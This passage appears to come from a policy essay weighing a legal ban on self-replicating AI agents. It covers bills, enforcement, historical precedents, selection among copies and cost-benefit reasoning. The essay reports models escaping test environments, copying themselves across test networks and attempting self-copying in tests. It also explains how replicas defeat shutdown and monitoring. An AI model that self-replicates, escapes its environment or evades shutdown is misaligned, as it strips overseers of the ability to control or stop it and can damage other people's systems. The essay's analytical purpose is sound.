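The heads of state and government were more cautious than the legislators. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. It asks companies for independent testing before deployment, and asks UN members to explore a new institution that could bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". The ability to replicate could become one of those thresholds, but the 22 signatories did not specify any,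 as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. In his response for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel wanted the leaders to go further on self-improvement rather than replication. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had already urged countries to limit self-improvement.

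Recent events may explain why replication gets so little attention. Sanders's office justified the bill with incidents from the summer of 2026, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems. In MeriTalk's account, no model set up a lasting copy of itself. A ban on self-replication alone would not have applied to any of these intrusions. The warning about household devices, which did concern replication, came in October, after the sponsors had written or outlined their bills.

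### The objection that a capability rule would ban AI already in use

Del Schlangen, writing in the magazine Reason in November 2026, argued that the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw systems that companies already run. The bill lists six precursor traits, defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. The sponsors had said, in a statement reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, that models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own description today's leading models have a prohibited trait.

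Schlangen also complained that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, although Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Casar presenting it as the bill's target. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer could be prosecuted for ignoring signs that a model had one of the traits, even if nobody had wanted the model to have it.

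The nearest thing to an answer came seven weeks before the article, from Khanna, who supports the bill. In IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, he describes the bill's target as AI that trains itself without human beings, which he says "we don't have the capability to do right now". If "automate" means doing all of the work without people, he may be right. But the bill also covers systems that "greatly accelerate" research, and METR had estimated in early November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was being used in research. It would be hard to argue that the bill clearly excludes such models. Khanna's account also contradicts the sponsors' statement about what models can already do.

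The sponsors could instead answer that they mean to cover existing systems. Casar said on introducing the bill that it would "immediately halt" the capacity for AI to develop new AI in place of humans, which suggests that the capacity already exists. Schlangen's objection would then be about the burden the policy imposes, and the sponsors could reply that the danger justifies it. They would still need to tell companies more clearly which models to switch off.

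A capability rule against replication would have the same difficulty, and there is stronger evidence that it would cover existing models, because Qwen3.6 in Palisade's tests and 11 systems in the Fudan group's tests have already copied themselves. If the rule covered possession, as the Sanders–Casar bill does for its precursor traits, anyone who had downloaded Qwen3.6 to summarise email would be breaking the law. Lawmakers could exempt models that were already public, but somebody could use those models to build a replicator now. They could also set the threshold above current models' abilities, but that would permit systems that have already spread through test networks.

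## Whether a prohibition could be enforced

How well governments could enforce a ban depends mostly on whom it has to cover. No inspector could check every computer for a downloaded copy of Qwen3.6, but it would be far easier to check the few companies that train the most capable models.

### Developers and cloud companies

The leading developers have known addresses, a lot to lose and employees who might report a breach, so a ban would probably change their behaviour more than anyone else's. The ban could require them to test each model for self-replication, protect its weights from theft and record each time one agent starts another. Those records would help auditors find unapproved copies on the company's own servers. If a copy got onto someone else's machine, the owner might notice it first.

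If a model replicates, a government could fine the company without proving that anyone there intended it, just as many pollution laws allow fines for spills without proof of intent. If a customer's agent makes the copies, the law could hold the customer responsible for their instructions and the developer responsible for anything the model does against those instructions.

A ban could require companies that rent out servers to verify their customers' identities and close any account that hosts a replicator. The models that AISI tested in 2025 had trouble passing identity checks. Cloud companies can see payments, traffic and computing load, but they can't easily see what a program is for. A replicator could look like a firm that is starting many copies of one model because its chatbot has suddenly become popular. The account holder is the obvious person to hold responsible, unless someone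 has stolen the account. A cloud company that ignored a warning could share the blame.

Large data centres are the best place to enforce a ban. They are expensive, they use too much electricity to hide easily, and nobody can train a leading model without one. If data-centre owners also kept replicators off their servers after training, the replicators would have to use smaller models than GLM-5.2 or run very slowly. A single data centre with 100,000 H100 chips would have about 2,500 times the computing power that Anthropic estimated for a botnet of two million cheap devices. Control over data centres would limit how capable replicators could be and make it hard for them to retrain themselves, but it would not prevent them from copying themselves between television boxes.

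### Once the weights are public

Controls on dangerous technology usually work best when some ingredient is scarce. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) says that efforts to limit nuclear weapons partly succeeded and notes that the raw materials were not widely available. The scarce ingredient in AI is the computing power needed for training. When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can get the trained model without paying to train it.

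The better of the two Qwen models in Palisade's tests fits on a cheap memory stick and runs on a chip that anyone can rent for a few dollars an hour. To stop people from running it, a government would have to watch an enormous number of ordinary computers and rented servers.

Publishing a model's weights is the easiest breach to notice, because the publisher announces it. The publisher is also easy to identify. But by the time a regulator objects, thousands of people may have the file. A court could order the publisher and the hosting site to take it down, which would discourage casual users, though others could repost it under a new name or in a compressed version that a search for the original file would miss. Safety training doesn't solve the problem, since anyone with the weights can train the model further and weaken its tendency to refuse.

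A ban therefore has to stop dangerous models before they are published, and it can only do so where the publisher is subject to the law. Llama and Gemma come from American companies, but the Qwen models and GLM-5.2, which did best among the open-weight models in the 2026 tests, come from Chinese ones. An American ban could keep American websites from hosting the Chinese models, but it would not stop their release.

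### Criminals, states and systems already loose

A criminal who hijacks other people's computers is already breaking the law, and one more offence may not deter him. A ban might do more to deter a student who wants to see whether a replicator works, or a programmer whom a criminal asks to write part of one. In most cases, the first sign of a breach would be infected machines. Finding the author might be harder than with an ordinary botnet. Investigators can often learn something from the messages between a botnet and its operator, but a replicator that carries its own model may not need an operator.

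Governments may want replicators for spying or sabotage, and their own courts are unlikely to stop them. A treaty could at least give other countries agreed grounds for inspections and sanctions. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but they could not find every copy of a replicator that fits on a memory stick. Jacobstein points out that countries violated the treaty against biological weapons on a massive scale from the start. Self-interest may restrain governments more than inspections would, because a replicator that its makers can't recall could infect their own country's machines.

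A ban can't deter a replicator that is already loose, but it could change what people are allowed or obliged to do about it. The law could require internet providers to quarantine infected customers, and model providers to cut off agents that other companies have identified as copies. It could also let officials delete copies from machines whose owners don't respond. Security researchers would probably notice the outbreak the way they notice other malware. If someone released the system deliberately, that person is responsible. If an agent began copying itself without being told to and the company behind it no longer exists, there may be nobody left to pay for the clean-up, unless the law had required the company to carry insurance.

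### The Morris worm

People have tried before to restrain programs that copy themselves. In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm to show how poor the internet's security was. He wanted it to spread widely without drawing attention, but he misjudged how often it would reinfect the same machines, and many of them crashed. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, says the worm reportedly infected up to 6,000 of the internet's roughly 60,000 computers within hours. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for killing it, but the worm had clogged the network, so they arrived too late. University experts removed it from most sites in two days.

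No federal law mentioned worms. The closest was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which made it a crime to access certain computers intentionally and without authorisation if doing so damaged information or blocked its use and caused a loss of at least $1,000. GAO warned that the act was untested against such programs and that the technical evidence might hinder prosecution. A jury still convicted Morris, who received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

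Morris appealed, arguing that he had not meant to cause any loss. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit ruled that the law required proof only that he intended the access, not the damage. By that reasoning, people who released an AI replicator onto other people's machines couldn't defend themselves by saying they expected it to stay small.

The case is less helpful if an agent breaks into a computer without being asked to. The judges quoted a Senate report on the act saying that Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. Congress has since rewritten the provision under which the jury convicted Morris, but prosecutors would still have to find a person who had the required intent.

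Nobody could check in advance whether people were obeying this law, since writing a worm takes only a computer and some skill. Most programmers never release one, but a few are enough to cause harm. GAO's *Information Security* describes ILOVEYOU, which spread by email in 2000, long after the Morris case. The comparison also understates the difficulty of controlling self-replicating AI, because Morris's worm disappeared from a computer when its owner switched it off and could not rewrite itself to evade removal.

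### The pause on recombinant DNA

A voluntary pause in biology had much better compliance. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until researchers had assessed the hazards or found ways to prevent the new molecules from spreading. The first kind used DNA that copies itself inside bacteria to give them resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, in combinations not known in nature. The second joined this self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might have spread among people. The signatories admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that some worthwhile research would suffer.

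According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause, although many scientists protested. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Most wanted to resume the work under strict rules, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976. The rules required stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The most dangerous work required airlocks and showers on the way out. Some experiments required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

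Congress passed no law on the matter, but the NIH could enforce its rules because it paid for most of the research and could withhold the money. Researchers also had to publish to advance their careers, so anyone who secretly did a forbidden experiment could not have taken credit for it.

AI companies have no common funder, and a company can make money from a model without publishing how it works. The biologists only postponed a few experiments for a year or two, whereas a ban on models that can replicate would take products away from people who already use them. Far more people can also download a model than could splice DNA in 1974.

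The pause doesn't show how well restraint works against a dangerous replicator, either. Within a few years, experience had convinced scientists that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH relaxed its rules. If a laboratory had secretly broken the rules, probably nothing bad would have happened and nobody would have found out.

### Guidelines for machines nobody had built

In 1999, a workshop organised by the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, and a sister institute drafted guidelines for machines that would build things molecule by molecule and might one day copy themselves. Under the 2000 version, artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The guidelines also discourage evolution. They recommend encrypting a machine's plans so that any copying error would scramble them and leave a mutant with nothing to build from.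 They also recommend that the machine depend on an artificial fuel or on instructions broadcast from outside, and that it leave a record of its copies.

These rules would stop the selection argument at its second premise, since a replicator whose variants all fail cannot evolve. A replicator that needs outside instructions would also have an off switch, which a loose AI system lacks. Researchers who build AI replicators for tests could do something similar. They could design their harness not to run if the agent's instructions had changed, and to require approval from a central server before making each copy. But this protects only against accidents with that harness, because anyone else who had the weights could write one without these features.

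We can't tell who complied with the central rule, against free-living replicators, because nobody could build one. By 2006, the guidelines had become a set of scorecards on which professionals, companies and governments rated their own compliance from 0 to 5, with no outside check. Jacobstein reports that openly discussing long-term risks and regulation made the guidelines harder to accept, even though the industry would have given up little by following the rule. He expected nanotechnology factories to work without free-living replicators. AI developers can't leave out the ability to replicate as easily, because it comes with skills that customers want.

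The guidelines argue against relying on a ban. A ban that was 100% effective could in theory avoid the risk, but if it was only 99.99% effective, the 0.01% it failed to stop would develop the technology. The workshop's participants therefore did not endorse a treaty, but they thought that surprise inspections and swift penalties might turn out better than the alternatives, even if enforcement was imperfect.

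### The call not to create mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria would consist of molecules that are mirror images of those in all known life. Immune systems and natural predators might not recognise them, so they could spread and kill on a huge scale. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) recommended that nobody create them, even with built-in safeguards, and that research with that goal "not be permitted". They also wanted to prevent production of a complete set of mirror genes or proteins, without restricting research on individual mirror molecules. Some of the 38 scientists had themselves hoped to make mirror bacteria one day.

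Compliance has so far been good. Two scientists wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of nobody who still aimed to create mirror organisms, and that nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a statement against it after a meeting in February 2025. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have ruled out paying for such work. In July 2026, the US government barred federal money for research it considers too dangerous, in a policy that mentions mirror organisms in a footnote, according to *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026). Violators can lose federal research funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). But Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that no government had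 yet passed a law against the research, and that controls on privately funded work would need the approval of Congress.

Compliance can be partly checked because making mirror life would take a laboratory years, a lot of money and unusual chemicals. Adamala and colleagues suggest monitoring who buys those chemicals. Even so, Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary of a study by the research organisation RAND, warns that there would be few reliable early signs. RAND wants the United States to work openly with China and other scientific powers because it thinks secrecy would be impossible to keep and destabilising.

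Self-replicating AI is much further along than mirror bacteria, which Adamala and colleagues thought were at least ten years away. AI models have already copied themselves across test networks. Nobody earns money from mirror bacteria, and the scientists argued that other methods could provide most of their possible benefits. Making mirror bacteria would also require ordering unusual chemicals, which copying an AI model does not.

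Mirror bacteria and AI models are more alike in how easily their safeguards can be removed. Adamala and colleagues expected that once someone had made a mirror bacterium that could live only in a laboratory, others could remove its safeguards fairly easily. Others can also fairly easily remove the safeguards from an open-weight model that its developer has trained to refuse certain requests. RAND's *Mirror Life* concludes that the only reliable defence is to prevent the first organism, since the knowledge needed to reproduce and modify it could spread quickly. This kind of prevention is still possible for more capable models whose weights are private, though not for models that are already public.

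### What an imperfect ban could still achieve

One reason to support a ban that binds only the most capable developers is that it could delay the most capable replicators. Those replicators would need the most capable models, and they could not copy the models' weights if the weights stayed private. The delay would last until someone outside the ban published an equally good model. In Palisade's tests, the better Qwen model outperformed the previous year's closed models, which suggests a delay of about a year for this kind of task. Device makers and internet providers could use a year to secure many easy targets. But the ban would do nothing about replicators built on small models that are already public, such as those in Zhou and Freeman's warning about household devices.

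A ban could also deter some people from trying to build replicators. Suppose 100 groups are trying and each has a 5% chance per year of starting a lasting outbreak. The table shows how long it would take before an outbreak was more likely than not, depending on how many groups the ban deterred. All the numbers are invented.

| Groups still trying | If each group's chance stays at 5% a year | If the chance doubles every year |
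|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 10 | 16 months | 14 months |
| 1 | 13½ years | 3½ years |

The Foresight argument is right that a few violators can be enough to cause an outbreak, but it leaves out how long they might take. Deterring 99 of the 100 groups would delay an outbreak by more than 13 years if the technology did not improve, and by less than four if it improved quickly. The actual delay might be even shorter, because the groups that obey a ban are probably not the ones most likely to cause an outbreak.

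Supporters can also argue that a ban would give officials legal grounds to remove replicators and prosecute the people behind them. Officials largely have these powers already when the machines are hijacked, as the Morris conviction shows. In January 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it had deleted malware from hundreds of privately owned routers with a court's permission. Investigators often lack a suspect or another country's cooperation, and a new offence would not provide either.

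Existing law is weaker when an agent copies itself onto a server it has paid for, or breaks into one without anyone having intended it. A narrow law could cover both cases by requiring operators to be able to stop every copy their agents make, and to pay for removing any they can't stop. A court could apply this law by looking at what had happened, without deciding what a model might be able to do.

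## Whether the selection argument justifies a prohibition

A government could take no position on natural selection and still require operators to be able to stop every copy their agents make. Several reasons for restricting self-replication would hold even if all the copies stayed identical.

### Reasons that don't depend on selection

One reason is that replicators on other people's machines steal electricity and computing power. They can also do damage by accident, as the Morris worm did when it crashed many computers within hours without evolving. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a report on tests of models for dangerous abilities, warns that replicating agents could spread out of control, take too many resources and disrupt other critical services, especially if they ignore quotas or instructions not to spread.

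Good intentions may not prevent a self-replicating program from doing harm. In 2003, somebody released a worm called Welchia, which removed another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw both worms had exploited. Welchia clogged networks as it searched for more machines to repair.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* considers two threats that don't require evolution: people deliberately releasing AI worms, and agents copying themselves on their own initiative. Palisade Research expects that even people with few resources may soon be able to deploy self-replicating agents. There is less evidence for the second threat. Leading agents have tried to copy themselves in controlled tests, but usually because something specific in the situation prompted them to, and AISI reported no spontaneous attempts.

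Another danger is losing control of one very capable system. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), once a system can replicate reliably, monitoring API calls and shutting down servers no longer work as safeguards. A handful of identical copies would be enough to defeat these safeguards, since each serves as a backup for the others. Because the danger depends heavily on how capable the system is, it is a good reason to worry about a leading model but not about a small model on television boxes.

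So the case for some restriction holds even if copies would not vary or selection would not make them worse, because theft and damage require little more than the first premise to be true. The earlier calculation, which gave a 33% chance that all five premises were true if each was 80% likely, therefore understates the case for a ban. This also explains how Boudry can reject much of the selection argument and still endorse a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

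### What selection adds

If copies never change, a regulator can estimate the harm from a replicator by studying one copy and multiplying by the number of copies. Selection could make that estimate outdated. *Robot Evolution*, an article about physical robots that reproduce, describes their continuing evolution as the hardest part of anticipating their risks. It adds that such robots could do significant harm with only animal-level intelligence, particularly if they worked together.

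Suppose testers correctly find a replicator harmless, but one new copy in a million has a change that makes it harmful. By the time the population has grown from one copy to 133,000, there is a 12% chance that at least one harmful copy has appeared. At a million copies, the chance is 63%. More testing of the original would not lower either figure, because the original doesn't have the fault. The harmful type then becomes common if the change helps copies spread, and otherwise stays rare or disappears.

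The selection argument matters most for policy on replicators that do no harm at first. A law that covered only theft and damage might allow a replicator that used almost no power and bothered nobody. The argument gives a reason to prohibit that replicator too, if nobody could stop its descendants. It is also a reason to act before the first release and to clean up outbreaks that would otherwise seem too small to bother with.

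Boudry thinks selection is a better reason for concern than instrumental convergence, the idea that staying in operation helps with almost any goal. He wrote in Quillette that natural selection is a proven way of producing selfish creatures and works as well in software as in carbon, whereas instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. He also pointed out that people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort. The mechanism is proven, but how quickly it would work on language-model agents is much less certain, and Boudry himself has millions of generations in mind.

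The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research claims that an efficient self-replicating system will sooner or later divert resources vital to human survival, since people and AI systems share them. This doesn't follow from selection alone, because a replicator that takes less may last longer. A replicator confined to household devices would also have little computing power, even after infecting millions of them. The centre is more convincing when it says that a replicator can do harm without being clever, as the rabies virus does when it manipulates its hosts.

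### The precautionary case

Müller and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle to argue that these dangers justify regulation. They cite the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which refers to "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation", but they replace the last two words with "[the potential damage]". The reasoning may well apply outside environmental policy, but the governments that adopted the declaration did not agree to apply it to software.

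Müller and colleagues kept the "cost-effective" condition, which is the harder one to meet. A ban meets it only if it reduces the danger with a reasonable burden compared with other ways of doing so. A rule against releasing replicators onto other people's machines would probably qualify, since hardly anyone has an honest reason to do that. A rule against possessing any model able to replicate probably wouldn't, because it would take useful models away from people who obey the law, while anyone willing to break it could keep a copy. Complete central control over AI reproduction, which the three researchers want, would remove far more of the risk if it worked, but it would require policing an enormous number of computers.

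Their second principle, that policy should address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, leaves out cost. It resembles the maximin rule in decision theory, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They also cite the "converging 'intuition'" of Hendrycks and their own team that governments should regulate immediately. This agreement is weaker support than it sounds because their original article had already drawn on Hendrycks's paper, so the two did not reach the view independently.

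### Objections to precaution, and some replies

The best-known objection comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) argues that strong versions of the principle give no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. He has in mind statements such as the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, which calls for precautions even where nobody has established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

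A principle that decides by the worst imaginable outcome could forbid both banning self-replication and not banning it. One expert imagines society collapsing because a replicator escaped, while another imagines it collapsing because defenders had given up the AI tools they needed to stop a hostile state's replicator. Boudry expects that people will need docile AI systems to hunt down feral ones.

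Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems workable only because people overlook some of the risks. They focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is, which he calls probability neglect. They also overlook the side effects of regulation. The rule that Müller and colleagues propose comes close to requiring probability neglect, because it depends only on whether some expert considers the outcome possible.

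Boudry gives examples of precaution that did harm. When several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, he says, they overlooked that COVID itself caused far more clots. The comparison with AI is limited because health authorities could count clots in vaccinated people and in COVID patients, but nobody has comparable figures for AI replicators. Boudry accepts that truly catastrophic and irreversible dangers may deserve special treatment, under what Sunstein calls an anti-catastrophe principle.

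In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel defends precaution against a broader version of Sunstein's complaint. He explains that critics think the principle is either trivial or incoherent. If it means only that people needn't be certain before they take precautions, no reasonable person disagrees. If it requires precautions against every plausible and serious hazard, it will often rule out the precautions themselves.

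Some defenders reply that the precautionary principle should apply only when the evidence of danger passes a fixed threshold. Steel points out that this fails whenever the evidence that the precaution itself would do harm passes the same threshold. That could easily happen here, since a capability ban would certainly take models away from their users, whereas a catastrophe from replicators is only possible. Others argue that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to do good. But a government that passes a regulation is acting, so any harm from the regulation counts as harm it has caused.

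Steel thinks proportionality is the better answer, if it is defined precisely enough. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book, *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, divides his definition into two requirements. A version of the principle must not recommend both for and against the same precaution, and it must prefer less burdensome precautions to more burdensome ones. A narrow ban on releasing uncontrolled replicators does well on both, because it is hard to think of a catastrophe the ban would cause and its burden is low. A capability ban may fail the first requirement if it weakens defenders, and should in any case wait until less burdensome measures have proved inadequate.

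Another defence limits the maximin rule to cases in which it seems reasonable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose proposal Steel discusses, would apply it when four conditions hold:

- nobody knows anything about the probabilities
- the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe
- the precaution costs very little
- every alternative might end in catastrophe

Any ban on self-replication fails the second condition because some people would disobey it. The narrow ban may satisfy the third, but a capability ban would not. Steel himself objects that a choice meeting all four conditions is so easy that many other decision rules would agree with maximin, so maximin offers little help with harder choices. Choosing among a narrow ban, a broad ban and no ban is one of those harder choices and requires at least a rough comparison of each option's benefits and drawbacks.

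### When a ban is worth its cost

That comparison has a simple structure. A ban is worth having if

p × r × H > C

Here p is the chance that an uncontrolled replicating population appears over some period without the ban, and H is the harm that population would do. r is the share of the expected harm that the ban would remove, and C is the ban's total cost, including benefits people give up.

Suppose that p is 10% over ten years, H is a trillion dollars and C is 20 billion. The expected harm is 100 billion dollars, so the ban has to prevent at least a fifth of it to break even. If it prevents half, it saves 50 billion. But if most of the danger comes from criminals, foreign states and models that are already public, the ban might prevent only 5%, which saves five billion. Tripling p to 30% would raise the saving only to 15 billion, still less than the ban costs. The ban may therefore not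 be worthwhile even if the danger is likely and severe.

Most of the earlier disagreements concern one or two of these terms:

- p: Anthropic and its critics disagree about how soon small models could spread on real devices, and Boudry and Müller's group about whether people are losing control of AI reproduction.
- H: The questions about opportunism and shutdown belong here. If copies grow greedier or harder to remove, H rises, and if defenders can clear them within weeks, it falls.
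- r: This depends mostly on enforcement, so nobody can work it out from evolutionary theory.
- C: Schlangen's complaint that a capability-based bill would outlaw systems already in use is about this term.

The argument from natural selection can raise H, and it can raise p because a population that adapts is more likely to last. It does little to raise r and may lower it, because imperfect control favours copies that can evade it. This reasoning about r applies fully when officials delete some of the copies already in circulation. It applies less to a law that deters people from releasing a replicator, because the law acts before there is a population to select from.

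Even if a ban prevents only a small share of outbreaks, r can be high. Imagine 100 equally likely outbreaks. Ninety-five use small public models and would each do a billion dollars of damage, while five use leading private models and would each do a trillion. A ban that stopped only those five would prevent 5% of the outbreaks but 98% of the harm. This is the best reason to ban replication at the leading developers even if nobody can enforce the ban elsewhere. It weakens once someone publishes an equally capable model, which in Palisade's tests seemed to take about a year.

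Someone who thinks that replicators could end civilisation might object that if H is a million times larger than C, even a tiny p and r are enough to justify a ban. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) similarly describes precaution as advice to put avoiding catastrophe first, at least in some circumstances, even when accepting the risk could bring large benefits. But a huge H also justifies every other measure that might help, so governments would need to know which measures remove the most risk. A ban with a low r would rank near the bottom.

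### Other ways to reduce the same risk

The table compares a narrow ban with four alternatives. It gives no numbers for r or C because nobody has measured them.

| Measure | What it could prevent | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ban on unapproved replication | Careless releases and experiments | People who ignore the law | Policing, and limits on some research |
| Rana and Singh's thresholds | Agents that change and spread within companies that comply | Replicators that outsiders build from public weights | Records and audits |
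| Licensing each deployment | Dangerous products from licensed companies | Small or foreign models outside the scheme | Delay, and a large regulator |
| Hardening devices | Break-ins by any replicator, whoever built it | Agents that rent their servers | Redesign and years of updates |
| Testing before weights are released | New open-weight models that replicate too well | Models already public | Testing, and the loss of models that fail |

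Rana and Singh want regulators to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" and to examine the whole agent, including its tools and memory, as well as the model inside it. They would ask whether the agent can start new instances, whether its prompts, memories or tools persist, whether it can change them, what pressures select among the variants, and what it can reach, such as cloud servers or a web browser. An agent with all five properties contains what they call a functional evolutionary loop.

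Rana and Singh would have developers of high-impact agents record how each version descended from earlier ones. This builds on the original *PNAS* article, whose abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, recommends treating model variants as genetic material. Rana and Singh would allow a release only if the agent could not obtain cloud servers or deploy itself without supervision. The agent would also have to run in an isolated environment, pass shutdown tests that its developer had specified beforehand and leave independent logs of its riskiest actions. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its issuer could revoke.

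The signatures are a clever way to interfere with selection. If an agent rewrote its instructions, its signature would no longer match, and any service that checked signatures could refuse to run it. Model providers could use this against personality self-replicators, which depend on them. But a replicator running its own weights on hijacked television boxes would ignore the signature.

Rana and Singh's proposal depends mostly on the first property, the ability to start new instances, because many popular chatbots already have persistent memories, ways to change them, competition for users and access to the web. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds but give no number for how much of any property is too much. Two of their release conditions, on cloud servers and self-deployment, effectively prohibit replication, so their plan amounts to a narrow ban for companies that comply, with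 better record-keeping.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that AI researchers were divided about red lines, and even supporters saw practical problems with them. One participant said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it matches the abstract risk people are worried about. The interviews were about AI that does AI research, but the same problem arises with replication. A rule against unsupervised self-deployment might catch a harmless program that adds servers at busy times, yet it would miss an agent that talked a person into typing the installation command.

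Licensing could catch problems before anyone used a system. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the Sanders–Casar bill would require government authorisation to develop or distribute certain advanced models, and approval before deployment. A new department could order a dangerous system to be taken offline, modified or disabled. Common Dreams reports that Khanna's bill would make it a crime to knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. Requiring approval for each deployment, rather than only testing the model, would let a regulator also examine the harness, which does much to determine whether a model can replicate.

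A licensing scheme would be expensive. If companies submitted 10,000 products a year and each took an inspector two working days, the regulator would need about 90 full-time inspectors, and companies would want approval again whenever they updated a product. An order to disable a system would help only if officials knew where it was running. The scheme would not cover unlicensed groups building on public model weights.

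Hardening devices avoids most of these problems because it works no matter who built the replicator or why. It would also reduce ordinary malware such as Mirai and Kimwolf, so some of the spending would be worthwhile even if p were zero. But people keep cheap devices for years, and an agent that pays for its own server doesn't have to break into anything. Even so, hardening is probably the measure that best fits the Rio Declaration's phrase "cost-effective", at least for replicators on household devices.

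Testing before release has the narrower purpose of catching a dangerous open-weight model while its developer can still withhold it. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the US government before public release. Testing reduces risk only if someone is willing and able to stop the release of a model that fails, and a voluntary process leaves that to the developer. The test would also have to measure what the model can do with a good harness, because once the weights are public, others can train away its reluctance to copy itself.

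A ban and hardening can stop some of the same outbreaks. If hardening removed 30% of the risk, a ban that would remove 5% on its own would remove a further 3.5% of the original risk, assuming it worked equally well against all the remaining risk. It would remove less if it mostly stopped outbreaks that hardening also stops, and the full 5% if it stopped only outbreaks that hardening misses, such as those started by agents that rent their servers. Before adding a ban, a government should therefore ask how much more it would prevent than other measures and existing laws already do.

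### The case for a narrow ban

The most defensible ban would forbid releasing or knowingly running an AI system that makes working copies of itself on other machines, unless the machines' owners have agreed and an identified operator can stop every copy. It would allow ordinary cloud scaling, research on isolated networks and possession of open-weight models. It would cover an agent that no one can control and that copies itself onto paid servers, a case existing computer-crime laws don't clearly forbid.

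The main attraction of a ban is its low cost. If the expected harm from self-replicating AI is $100 billion, a ban that cost $100 million would break even by reducing that harm by 0.1%. Deterring a few reckless students or careless companies might be enough. A replicator that nobody can stop also has few legitimate uses, since even a replicator that repairs security holes could do its work with an off switch. Supporters therefore need to show only that selection could plausibly make replicators dangerous, not that it would.

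A simple prohibition is also hard for a company under commercial pressure to argue its way around. One former researcher at a leading laboratory, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This is a reason to keep the rule short and apply it even to harmless replicators. If companies could argue that their replicator was safe, regulators would have to predict how it would evolve, which is the judgement they are least able to make.

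### The case against any special rule

Someone who accepts all the dangers can still argue that a ban would add almost nothing. Breaking into other people's computers is already a crime, and the criminals and states most likely to release a replicator would ignore one more law. Careless developers could be held liable under general law for what their software does. If existing law and better-protected devices had already removed nearly all the risk that a ban could remove, r would be close to zero, and even a small C would be too large to justify a ban.

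The burden of a ban might also grow. Lawmakers could start by banning uncontrolled copies and, after an incident, extend the ban to every model able to make one. Security researchers might give up useful work because they weren't sure it was legal. *Instrumental succession*, an article about the gradual transfer of decisions to AI systems, recommends great care but warns against "unnecessary guardrails or technical blocks" to the growth of AI capabilities. It also argues that governance has to address the behaviour of companies and states as well as AI systems. The second point is more useful here, since a company can profit from thousands of unsafe agents without letting any of them copy itself.

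The objection is strong against a capability rule but weaker against the narrow ban, because it leaves out the gap in existing law for agents that pay for their own servers. Lawmakers could close that gap without singling out AI by requiring anyone who releases a self-copying program to be able to stop it. Such a law would deal with theft, damage and loss of control just as effectively as an AI ban. A separate rule for AI makes most sense if AI replicators are more likely than ordinary worms to start out harmless and become dangerous, which depends on whether their copies would inherit useful changes.
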